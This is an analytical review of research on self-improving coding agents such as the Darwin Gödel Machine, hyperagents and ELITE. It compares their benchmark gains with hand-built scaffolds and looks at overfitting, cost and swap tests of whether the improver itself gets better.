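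On Polyglot, DGM started below Aider, the coding assistant whose developers created the benchmark, and finished well above it. Zhang and colleagues chose Aider as a representative hand-built agent and say people had developed and tested it against Polyglot for over a year. That cannot be right, because the benchmark came out in December 2024, about four months before the comparison. Aider's developers also use Polyglot mainly to compare language models, so they may not have tried to maximize any one model's score.

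These scores are now old. On 60 of DGM's SWE-bench tasks, a starting agent with the small 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solves 68.3% before any self-improvement. When OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in 2026, the best published score on all its tasks was 80.9%. Scores have risen even faster on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI suggested. The best result in November 2025 was 45.8% of 731 tasks. A year later, a simple hand-built agent with Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.7% of a 60-task subset, and a self-rewritten version of it solved 83.3%.

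### A one-task lead over SWE-agent

A fairer comparison gives both agents the same model and budget, and tests them on tasks that the search did not use. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its system, HGM, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

The first HGM run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and made 8,000 task attempts. With GPT-5 mini solving the tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed GPT-5 mini agent on the leaderboard. But that score was measured on the same 500 tasks used in the search.

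Wang and colleagues then compared the final agent with SWE-agent, a well-known hand-built system, on SWE-bench Lite. Both agents used GPT-5 mini. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 93 also appear in SWE-bench Verified, so the researchers report results with and without those 93.

| Agent | All 300 tasks | 207 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HGM's first agent | 44.0% | 34.8% |
| SWE-agent | 47.6% | 39.6% |
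| HGM's final agent | 49.0% | 40.1% |

HGM's final agent solved 83 of the unseen tasks, and SWE-agent solved 82. HGM's first agent solved 11 fewer than its final one, so the search turned a clearly worse agent into one about as good as SWE-agent. This supports the paper's claim of "human-level" agent design, if "human-level" means matching one good open-source agent.

Wang and colleagues also report that their agent scored 57.3% on all 300 tasks with GPT-5, against 56.7% for the best entry on the leaderboard. That entry was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. On SWE-bench-Live Lite, a benchmark of more recent tasks, their agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, ahead of the previous best of 24.7%. They see this as further evidence that HGM's agents carry over to newer tasks and models, but this comparison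 may have the same problem.

### Hyperagents outside coding

On tasks outside coding, Zhang and colleagues compared hyperagents with published hand-built solutions and with a version of DGM whose diagnosis prompt they had rewritten for each task. The table gives medians of five runs on test tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals are rough because they come from resampling only five runs.

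| Task | Hyperagents | DGM customised by hand | Published solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper acceptance | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.630 |
| Robot reward design | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) | 0.348 |
| Maths grading | 0.610 (0.510–0.680) | not compared | 0.670 |

The published solution for paper acceptance is the reviewing agent from AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers automatically. The hyperagents' median is eight points higher, but their interval extends below the reviewer's score, and some runs did not beat it. The reviewer may be a weak baseline for this task, because its designers built it to review papers in general, while the hyperagents could learn from conference decisions like the ones in the test.

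The robot result is more consistent, since the whole interval lies above 0.348. But the published solution here is just a formula that rewards the robot for the height of its body. The hyperagents almost always found formulas that made the robot jump instead of standing tall. The customised DGM often did not, and its median score equals the simple formula's. A robotics expert who knew that jumping was allowed might also have written a better formula, so this result is weak evidence against expert design.

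The hyperagents' lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant on either task, but they removed the need for people to write a new diagnosis prompt for each task.

Maths grading had the strongest hand-built baseline, and the hyperagents did not beat it. That baseline, ProofAutoGrader, was published with the benchmark and matched the human experts' grades on 67.0% of the test solutions. After 200 iterations, hyperagents that started from the basic agent reached a median of 61.0%. Those that started from agents developed on the other two tasks reached 64.0%, with an interval from 55.0% to 72.0%.

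### Starting from a hand-built agent

A self-rewriting system can also start from a hand-built agent and try to improve it. This is a harder test than starting from a basic agent, because people have already made many of the easy improvements.

When Zhang and colleagues gave a hyperagent ProofAutoGrader as its starting task agent, accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test solutions and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full grading benchmark. The full benchmark gives a more precise estimate, but it includes the tasks used in the search. The average size of the grading error hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. Since the new grader made fewer mistakes, its remaining mistakes must have been slightly larger on average. Someone who only needs exact grades would prefer the new grader, but it is barely better for estimating how good a solution is.

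The most recent result for coding agents comes from *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren et al., 17 November 2026), which describes a system called ELITE. In each round, the agent writes seven different changes to its own code, each starting from the same version. It then compares the resulting programs and combines the parts that work well together into one new version. Automatic checks make sure the new version runs, but benchmark scores don't affect which changes the agent keeps.

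Ren and colleagues started ELITE from the latest release of mini-swe-agent, the hand-built agent that had beaten more elaborate scaffolds in the BOBA tests. They used Claude Opus 5.5 throughout. Ten rounds produced six accepted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 71.7% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| After the first accepted change | 73.3% | – | – |
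| After the third | 80.0% | – | – |
| After the sixth | 83.3% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

This is probably the best evidence so far that self-rewriting can improve a good hand-built agent. The model is current, and the final version was not chosen by its score on the test tasks, so selection luck cannot explain its lead. But the scores come from a single run on small subsets, and the gain on SWE-bench Pro is seven of 60 tasks. Some of that gain could also come from extra computation, if later versions do more work on each task.

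### Tools that last for one task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from mini-SWE-agent, but its agent improves itself while solving a task. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and can only run shell commands. Live-SWE-agent adds instructions telling the model that it may write its own tools, and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

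For example, for one task about library records, it wrote a program that displayed the contents of files in a specialised format. It also wrote simpler tools, such as a file editor that warns the agent when it cannot find the text to replace, which a common shell command for the same job does not do.

On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent beat mini-SWE-agent with each of four models.

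| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04, $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28, $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56, $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46, $0.48 |

The gains are small, between 16 and 24 tasks, but they appear with every model in the table and mostly cost little. In a smaller test, however, the agent did worse than mini-SWE-agent with some weaker models.

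These results do not show lasting self-improvement, because the agent discards its tools after each task, though the researchers plan to save them for later. In a small test, most of the gain also depended on a reminder that a person had written. On a sample of 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 62%. Telling the agent at the start that it could write tools raised this to 64%, and adding the reminder after every step raised it to 76%.

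Live-SWE-agent also did better than systems that spend hundreds of hours searching for a better scaffold. With GPT-5 mini on the same 60 tasks, it solved 65.0%, versus 56.7% for HGM, 53.3% for DGM and 50.0% for SICA. But those systems started from a basic agent that solved 40% of these tasks, while Live-SWE-agent started from mini-SWE-agent, which solves 59.8% of the whole benchmark with the same model. The better starting point may explain most of the difference. Anyone who wants a good agent, rather than to study self-improvement, should probably start from the best scaffold people have already built.

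Xia and colleagues compared their agent, Live-SWE-agent, with SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and includes hand-built tools for viewing and editing files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and SWE-agent solved 43.6%. II-Agent, another open scaffold in their chart, solved 45.1% with the same model, about five tasks fewer than Live-SWE-agent.

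### Do the gains carry over to other benchmarks?

A scaffold people have used on many kinds of work may be more useful than one a search has fitted to a single benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested this by evaluating the best agent from each of DGM's two runs on the other run's benchmark.

| Agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent from the SWE-bench run | 50.0% | 28.9% |
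| Best agent from the Polyglot run | 24.5% | 30.7% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent from the Polyglot run, but the Polyglot agent's improvements carried over to SWE-bench much less well. That agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent and about half the score of the hand-built OpenHands. One likely reason is that fixing a large project requires most of the skills needed for a short exercise, plus others, such as finding the right file, that short exercises rarely test. Harder and more varied tasks are therefore probably better for a search.

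A run that used only Python exercises from Polyglot gave a better result. Its final agent beat Aider on the other languages too, and did about as well on them as an agent from a run that used every language.

More recent tests are less favourable to DGM. Ren and colleagues ran DGM, HGM and ELITE three times each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting all three from the same agent. DGM and HGM used 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. The table gives the average scores.

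| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained 27 to 28 points on the tasks they had searched on and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. If Ren and colleagues had reported only the results on the searched tasks, both systems would have looked better than ELITE.

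Overfitting to the 60 tasks may not fully explain DGM's and HGM's gains, even though they found little that helped elsewhere. ELITE gained 25.6 points on the same tasks without using their scores, so a large gain there doesn't require overfitting. The first agent may have had a weakness that mattered mainly on SWE-bench Pro.

More of the gains carried over with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. DGM and HGM each gained six points on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, HGM gained eight points and DGM gained none. These figures come from one run of each system.

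Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with HGM when they took scaffolds from a search on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro. HGM's scaffold scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%, although the difference is probably only two tasks. The scaffold from their own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, scored 26.7%. Gains from a search can carry over to another benchmark, but a high score on the search tasks doesn't reliably predict whether they will.

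### What the search costs

DGM's original run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs by Ren and colleagues show that the same kind of search is now far cheaper.

| System | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 43 hours, $45 | 48 hours, $125 |
| HGM | 16 hours, $30 | 20 hours, $90 |
| ELITE | 5 hours, $8 | 7 hours, $20 |

The $45 run was also much smaller than the original. It made about 25 changes to the agent instead of 80, and used 810 task attempts instead of about 3,800. The total cost per attempt was roughly 6 cents, compared with $5.80 in the original run, so most of the saving comes from cheaper models.

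ELITE uses even fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) because it doesn't run candidate agents on benchmark tasks. It used about 80 million with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 2.9 billion for DGM.

Dollar costs also don't show differences in hardware or waiting time. The Mendel Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run used an open model on eight H100 graphics processors for 96 hours. Wang and colleagues instead report the processor time allocated to each system, which was 517 hours for HGM on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 1,231 hours for DGM.

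These costs are harder to compare with the cost of human design. Zhang and colleagues note that companies pay skilled engineers to build the leading agents, but they don't estimate how much. People also spent time designing DGM and its first agent. An agent like OpenHands has many users with different needs, so only part of the work on it went toward its benchmark score. At $22,000 a run, it was unclear whether the search saved money. At $45, the search is probably cheaper than a day of an engineer's time, and the main question is whether its result is as good as an engineer's.

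### Systems tuned by experts

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DGM's best agent fell short of the leading closed systems in 2025. They wondered whether a longer run might eventually overtake those systems, but did not try one.

Xia and colleagues say that Live-SWE-agent outperformed every existing agent on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025. It scored 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, and the best commercial score was Anthropic's 77.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two agents used different models, and their scores differ by one task. The paper's chart allows a better comparison because it also includes the scores developers published for their own models.

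| Model | Live-SWE-agent | Developer's own result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.4% | 72.8% |

In same-model comparisons, Live-SWE-agent did slightly better than Google's system and worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. OpenAI used GPT-5's high reasoning setting, which may explain some of its lead. The developers also chose their own test conditions, so the differences between scaffolds are uncertain. These results do not support the claim that agents with self-built tools generally beat expert-tuned systems.

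The most striking score comes from the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose final agent solved 93.3% of the full Polyglot benchmark with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The published score for GPT-5, a much larger model, is 88.0%. The agent failed only 15 of the 225 exercises. Even if all 15 were among the 165 or so that the search had not used, it solved about 150 of those, so overfitting to the search tasks cannot explain its score.

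Liu and colleagues compare a rewritten scaffold on a Qwen model with published scores for other models, which used a different scaffold and different rules about second attempts. The starting agent solved 50.8% of the search tasks, so the result shows that its scaffold limited the model. But they do not include an expert-built agent that uses the same Qwen model, so the result does not show whether a person could have improved the scaffold just as well.

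## Does the system get better at improving itself?

If a system has become better at improving itself, its current improver should improve a given starting agent more than its first improver would have. A single run cannot show this, because the agent changes along with its improver, so the later improver is working on a different agent.

Chen and colleagues write g(s, I) for the expected gain on held-out tasks when improver I works on a system in state s with a fixed budget. The state covers everything the system keeps apart from the improver. At state s, a later improver I′ is better than an earlier improver I if

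g(s, I′) > g(s, I)

A run starts with state S₀ and improver I₀, then moves to S₁ and I₁, and so on. It therefore gives evidence about g(S₀, I₀) and g(S₁, I₁), but comparing the two improvers requires running both from the same state.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a system can be in state A or state B, and it scores zero in both. Any improver raises the score by an average of 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. In one run, the earlier improver happens to start from A and the later one from B.

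| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (not observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The two improvers are equally good, but the observed gain is eight times larger the second time. Comparing only agents with equal scores would not reveal this, because both states score zero.

Something similar could easily happen on the paper-acceptance task. An agent with excellent rules for judging papers would still score zero if it had the first hyperagent's formatting fault. One small fix would then raise its score greatly, and whichever improver made that fix would look very good at improving agents.

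Gains also usually shrink as a score nears its maximum, even if the improver is getting better. So neither an accelerating score curve nor a flattening one shows whether the improver got better.

More runs of the same kind may not help either. Chen and colleagues consider a system whose state fully determines its improver, which is nearly true when the improver changes only through edits that the system keeps. For any such system, they construct a second one in which each state leads to the same gains as in the first, but the gains don't depend on the improver. The two systems produce the same data in any number of runs, so the data cannot show whether the improver matters.

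### The swap test

In a swap test, an earlier and a later improver each start with an identical copy of one system and the same budget, and researchers compare the agents they produce on held-out tasks. The results would fill in both cells of a column in the table above.

A swap test of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could have the first and final agents each edit a separate copy of the first agent's code for, say, 20 iterations. The edited copies would not make any edits themselves, so each improver would stay the same throughout.

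The result applies only to the starting agent used. An improver that is very good at repairing a crude agent may be no better than its predecessor at refining a strong one, so it helps to repeat the test with several starting agents.

Researchers more often compare two whole runs, one in which the improver can change and one in which the original improver makes every edit. This tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile. If the run with the changing improver does better by more than chance, the changes to the improver must have mattered at some point. But the two runs edit different versions of the system, and one lucky early edit may have made later improvements easier in that run. Its latest improver might still do no better than the original from the same starting point.

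### Runs in which the improver stays fixed

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of DGM in which the first agent edited every parent that the outer loop picked. Scores rose in the early iterations, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both SWE-bench and Polyglot. Of the DGM experiments, this one most directly supports the assumption that better coders are better at self-modification. But it compares whole runs, so it does not show how the final agent would have done from the first agent's starting point.

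*Hyperagents* reports a much larger difference from the same kind of comparison. The table shows median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Improver can change | Improver fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper acceptance | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Robot reward design | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

Zhang and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. They conclude that the gains come partly from a better improver.

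The size of the first difference is misleading, though. An agent that guessed in the right format would get about half the papers right, so a median of zero suggests that the fixed improver usually failed to correct the format in 100 attempts. It is little evidence of how well the improver could have improved the agent's judgement.

The format problem may have affected the robot scores too, because each run covered both tasks. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right was not fully tested on either task, and the outer loop counted the remaining tests as zeros. The fixed improver may have had trouble on the robot task partly because the search had little information about which agents were good at it.

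*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) reports much smaller differences. Its agent looks for weaknesses to fix by reading records of earlier editing sessions, which contain its reasoning, tool calls and the changes it made. Like ELITE, the system does not use benchmark scores to guide its edits. Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations and can read each other's records.

SelfSearch improved the average score of the two final agents in all six combinations of three benchmarks and two model families. One search with DeepSeek models cost $4.03 and produced a scaffold that solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, matching the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model.

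To test the role of the improver, Yang and colleagues had the first agent do all the editing in both lines. It could still read the records, and its edits still accumulated. They tested the final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek-V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| After ten generations, fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| After ten generations, changing improver | 76.2% | 86.7% |

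Keeping the improver fixed lowered scores by 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, an average of two and three and a half tasks per agent. With GPT, one of the two lines solved one more task when the improver was fixed. The results lean towards a benefit from letting the improver change, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, and each setting had only one search. Yang and colleagues leave the consistency of the gains across searches to further work.

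The code is clearer evidence that the improver was changing. In the sixth generation, one of the GPT agents wrote itself a tool for reading the long records of earlier editing sessions, and the other line copied it in the next generation. Using the tool revealed that several short excerpts could add up to an oversized response, so the eighth generation added an overall limit.

The final GPT agents never used this reader on any of the 269 benchmark tasks that Yang and colleagues examined. It was useful only for self-improvement, so it could affect benchmark scores only through later edits. People had, however, instructed the GPT agents to seek "greater ability to improve agents".

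### Moving a hyperagent to maths grading

Zhang and colleagues went further with hyperagents, measuring how well improvers developed on tasks involving papers and robots could improve an agent at maths grading, a task new to the improvers.

Their measure is called improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed improver gets k iterations to produce new task agents from a starting agent and its descendants. The agent with the best validation score then takes the final test:

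imp@k = test score of the selected agent − test score of the starting agent

With k = 50, an improver that raised an agent's score from 0.10 to 0.45 would have an imp@50 of 0.35. The improver goes back to its original version before every iteration, so it can't get better during the test.

Zhang and colleagues chose one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs. They looked for agents whose descendants improved quickly, using the formula

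G(i) = average over descendants j of (α_j − α_i) × 0.6^d

Here α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. Suppose an agent's child, grandchild and great-grandchild score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 higher than it does. They contribute 0.060, 0.072 and 0.065, so G is about 0.066. The discount reduces the credit for improvements that came many edits later.

This formula has the same problem as a single run, because an agent in a state like B would have fast-improving descendants with any improver. But it only selected the candidates, which the maths task then tested separately.

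The transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial hyperagent. Zhang and colleagues also transferred agents from the version of DGM that they had customised by hand for papers and robots. Those agents had a median of 0.0 as well, so doing well on the earlier tasks was not enough. DGM's fixed diagnosis step may have limited them.

Chen and colleagues did not count the hyperagent result as a swap test, because the task agent had moved to the new task along with the improver. The initial and transferred task agents both scored zero on maths grading, like states A and B in the example, but the transferred agents might still have been easier to improve.

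The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 answers this objection. Zhang and colleagues split the code changes that produced each hyperagent into those affecting the task agent and those affecting the improver, and moved each set separately. Chen and colleagues must have coded an earlier version, because they used the latest versions available when they froze their search, which ran to 17 October.

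| What moved to maths grading | Median imp@50 | All five runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Task agent and improver | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

The first and third rows compare the initial improver with later ones. Both started from the same task agent and had 50 iterations per run. The worst run with a later improver gained more (0.55) than the best run with the initial improver (0.13). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the edits in every run, so the difference must come from the improver's scaffold. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that a system with a frozen model has improved its own improver.

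The improvers may have learned something fairly narrow. On maths grading, as on paper acceptance, the starting agent's first obstacle was its answer format. Once that is fixed, a score above 0.5 may be quite easy to reach. In one run, the initial improver gained 0.56 when it started from a transferred task agent. Much of the later improvers' lead may therefore come from being better at finding and fixing this one kind of fault. That is a real improvement, but it would help much less with an agent that already worked.

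Zhang and colleagues instead credit general abilities such as tracking scores and keeping notes between iterations. They base this on reading the agents' code, not on an experiment that removes each feature in turn.

A swap test from a stronger starting agent would help settle this. Zhang and colleagues have run half of one, in which a transferred improver raised the score of the hand-built ProofAutoGrader. The other half would give the initial improver the same grader and the same 200 iterations.

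The two improvers may also have used different amounts of computation. Both had 50 iterations, but an improver that reads notes and analyses past scores may use more in each. Chen and colleagues warn that an equal number of proposals does not guarantee equal use of tokens or time.

### Do the improvements compound?

A better improver might produce a still better one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting hyperagents keep changing their improvers during 200 iterations of maths grading. Runs that started with the transferred agents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started with the initial agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

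In the earlier test, where the transferred improver could not change, the median reached 0.630 after 50 iterations. The new runs were four times as long and let the improver change from the first iteration, but their median was only 0.01 higher. The hyperagents that started from scratch almost caught up. The inherited improver seems to have sped up early progress more than it improved the final result.

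The advantage may also be larger than this task showed. All these scores are close to the hand-built grader's 0.670, and each test used only 100 solutions, so a difference of 0.03 is three solutions.

Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard for compounding. Researchers would need to take improvers from several points in a run, give them all the same starting point and budget, and check whether the increase in gain from one improver to the next keeps growing. Gains of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 from three successive improvers would be compounding. Gains of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 would show that the improver was still getting better, but more slowly. The maths-grading experiment compares the initial improver with only one later improver from each run, which is too few to tell these cases apart.

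### Swap tests in other systems

STOP suits a swap test because its improver is a separate program. Zelikman and colleagues tested the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved version did better than the seed improver with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with AIDE², a system that rewrites agents for AI research. These agents work on problems such as training a model to reach a higher score or finding a faster algorithm, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. The models stay fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the agents, and Gemini 3 Flash runs them.

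In an eight-day run, the average score on the tasks used to select agents rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that people had developed over two years. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and two more runs of the same procedure accepted two and four. Those counts are weak evidence of progress, because Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop in which nothing improves would accept about four of 99 changes by luck. The results on four benchmarks that the search had not used are more convincing, because the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one on all of them.

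The hand-built agent proposed all the changes in that run, so these gains came from an improver that never changed. To test whether a discovered agent would be a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran it and the hand-built agent three times each from the same start. The two sets of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers call the result inconclusive, citing noise in both loops and the high cost of more runs.

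The discovered agent therefore showed no clear lead as an improver, despite its lead on research tasks, though three runs of each agent could easily miss a modest difference. The test also left out the simple agent the search started from. The discovered agent could be a much better improver than that one and still only match an agent that experts had spent two years developing.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. As Chen and colleagues describe the experiment, the original improver raised one copy of a system by 4.9 points, while an updated improver raised another copy of the same system by 7.2 points with the same budget.

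This is a proper swap test, but the model may not have been frozen. MetaRSI can create new training data, edit the scaffold, or train the model's weights, and a further layer revises the policy for choosing among these changes. If training contributed to the 7.2 points, the result shows that an improver can get better at directing a mixture of training and scaffold changes. Tan and colleagues describe a route that leaves the weights alone, and repeating the comparison with only that route would make it relevant to frozen models.

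Swap tests like these are rare. In Chen and colleagues' survey of papers on recursive self-improvement, 26 studies claimed a better improver, and 23 of them reported some related comparison. The new process did better in 22 of those, but most of the comparisons tested something other than what a swap test measures.

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
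| Swap test without a clearly matched budget | 3 |
| Changing improver against a fixed one | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as fixing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four in the first row are STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. All but STOP reported a clear advantage for the later improver. MASS compared two generations of a model as improvers, so its result may also depend on new weights.

Chen and colleagues also examined 20 well-known works on self-improvement. Eight claimed to have produced a better improver, but only STOP had compared an earlier improver with a later one from identical starting points. The new version of *Hyperagents* would probably be the second to make that comparison.

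## How the gains depend on the model inside the scaffold

Companies often release new models, so a scaffold that took weeks to develop may soon have to work with a different one. Zhang and colleagues tested such a switch with the best agent from DGM's SWE-bench run. They replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two other models and ran the first and final agents on 200 tasks.

| Model | First scaffold | Final scaffold | Gain in points |
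|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The new scaffold helped all three models, so the search had not just fitted it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But o3-mini gained much less than the others. It had the highest score in the first scaffold and the lowest in the final one, by 17 points. Three models are too few to tell whether the scaffold suits Anthropic's models better than OpenAI's or o3-mini was worse at using the extra tools.

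### Newer tests of transfer

A scaffold developed with a weak model can also help a much stronger one. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold search run with a Qwen model raised that model's average success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. The same scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini also used more of the scaffold. It used one component, a recipe for task-specific calculations, in 94.2% of its attempts, while the Qwen model used it in only 30.8%, even though the scaffold had been developed with Qwen.

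*TTHE* (2026) reports even larger gains on a small batch of questions from BIRD, a benchmark where models write database queries. A scaffold evolved with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5's score from 36% to 68% and MiMo V2.5's from 32% to 56%. The search had developed the scaffold for that same batch, so these results show that it transfers to new models but don't test whether it transfers to new questions.

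Transfer can also fail. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) built scaffolds for software security tasks and swapped them between models. The scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. It raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but a scaffold built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. Each model gained most from its own scaffold, and building one took only a few hundred practice attempts. For these tasks, building a new scaffold for each model is probably better than reusing one built for another model.

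### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

A stronger model may do on its own what a weaker model needed a scaffold to do. The best evidence comes from hand-built scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared scaffolds for machine-learning engineering, where an agent trains a model to make good predictions on a given dataset. Each scaffold had the same model, the same hardware and 24 hours per task.

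Their simplest agent, Malena, works in one long session. It can read and write files, run code, submit answers and check how much time is left. With every frontier model they tested, Malena did at least as well as four elaborate open-source systems. One of those systems, MLEvolve, did better on average with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The scaffold still mattered in one respect, because letting the model run code and inspect the data itself helped far more than any other change. Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding search procedures or more agents. Running three agents in parallel and letting them message one another lowered the share of tasks on which the system would have won a medal from 55.7% to 33.3%. The logs showed that the agent was already trying different approaches, refining the promising ones and reusing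 earlier work, which may explain why the additions helped so little.

DGM's best agent gained similar features for making repeated attempts and choosing between solutions. Some of these might be unnecessary with a current model, but Brilliantov and colleagues did not test evolved scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a better model or more reasoning often helped more than switching between scaffold variants. All the variants kept some code designed for those games, so the comparison does not show how the models would do without such code.

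*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a search that failed to improve the scaffold around DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting scaffold solved 70.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Of ten new versions, the best equalled that score, and the other nine solved between 64.0% and 69.7%. The paper concludes that stronger models leave little room for a better scaffold.

The ten failed attempts in *Task-CoEvolve* are weak evidence that there were no improvements to find, and its search may have missed some. On the same benchmark, Tan and colleagues had six frontier models improve their own scaffolds. All six gained, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which started at 83.4% and 84.5%, well above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself, DGM and two other systems gained more than 25 points on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks.

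### How strong the improver has to be

A model must be able to use a scaffold, but improving one also takes diagnosis, planning and careful editing. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) tested how much of that work people can leave to the model. Their systems improve a "skill", a set of written instructions that another model follows.

The study compared two ways of organising the work. SkillOpt is a fixed pipeline that runs a batch of tasks, analyses successes and failures separately, makes limited edits and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. In Open-Ended Optimization (OEO), the improver chooses which evidence to gather, what to rewrite and when to stop, though people still set the goal, the budget and the final test.

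With GPT-5.5 as the improver, OEO beat SkillOpt in seven of eight settings and tied in the other. Xue and Yang then tried weaker improvers on two of the benchmarks, with the small model Qwen3.5-4B following the instructions in each test.

| Improver | LiveMath, OEO | LiveMath, SkillOpt | SearchQA, OEO | SearchQA, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | no valid action | 55.6% | no valid action | 65.8% |
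| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The original instructions scored 30.6% on LiveMath, a set of maths questions, and 66.9% on SearchQA, a set of trivia questions. The medium model therefore improved both sets of instructions without a pipeline, but improved them more with one. The smallest model could not issue a valid command in OEO. In SkillOpt, it raised the LiveMath score by 25 points but made the SearchQA instructions slightly worse.

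This is good evidence that a fixed procedure can make up for a weaker improver, but the exact crossover is uncertain. Each score comes from one run, and GPT-5.5's lead over SkillOpt on LiveMath is only five questions out of 124. Xue and Yang also limited the medium model in OEO to the number of tokens GPT-5.5 had used, while SkillOpt kept its full budget, which allowed more test attempts. With more attempts, the medium model might have narrowed the gap.

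GPT-5.5 also needed the feedback. When it rewrote the instructions once without running any tasks, its rewrite did worse than OEO in all four settings tested, and on LiveMath it scored below the original instructions.

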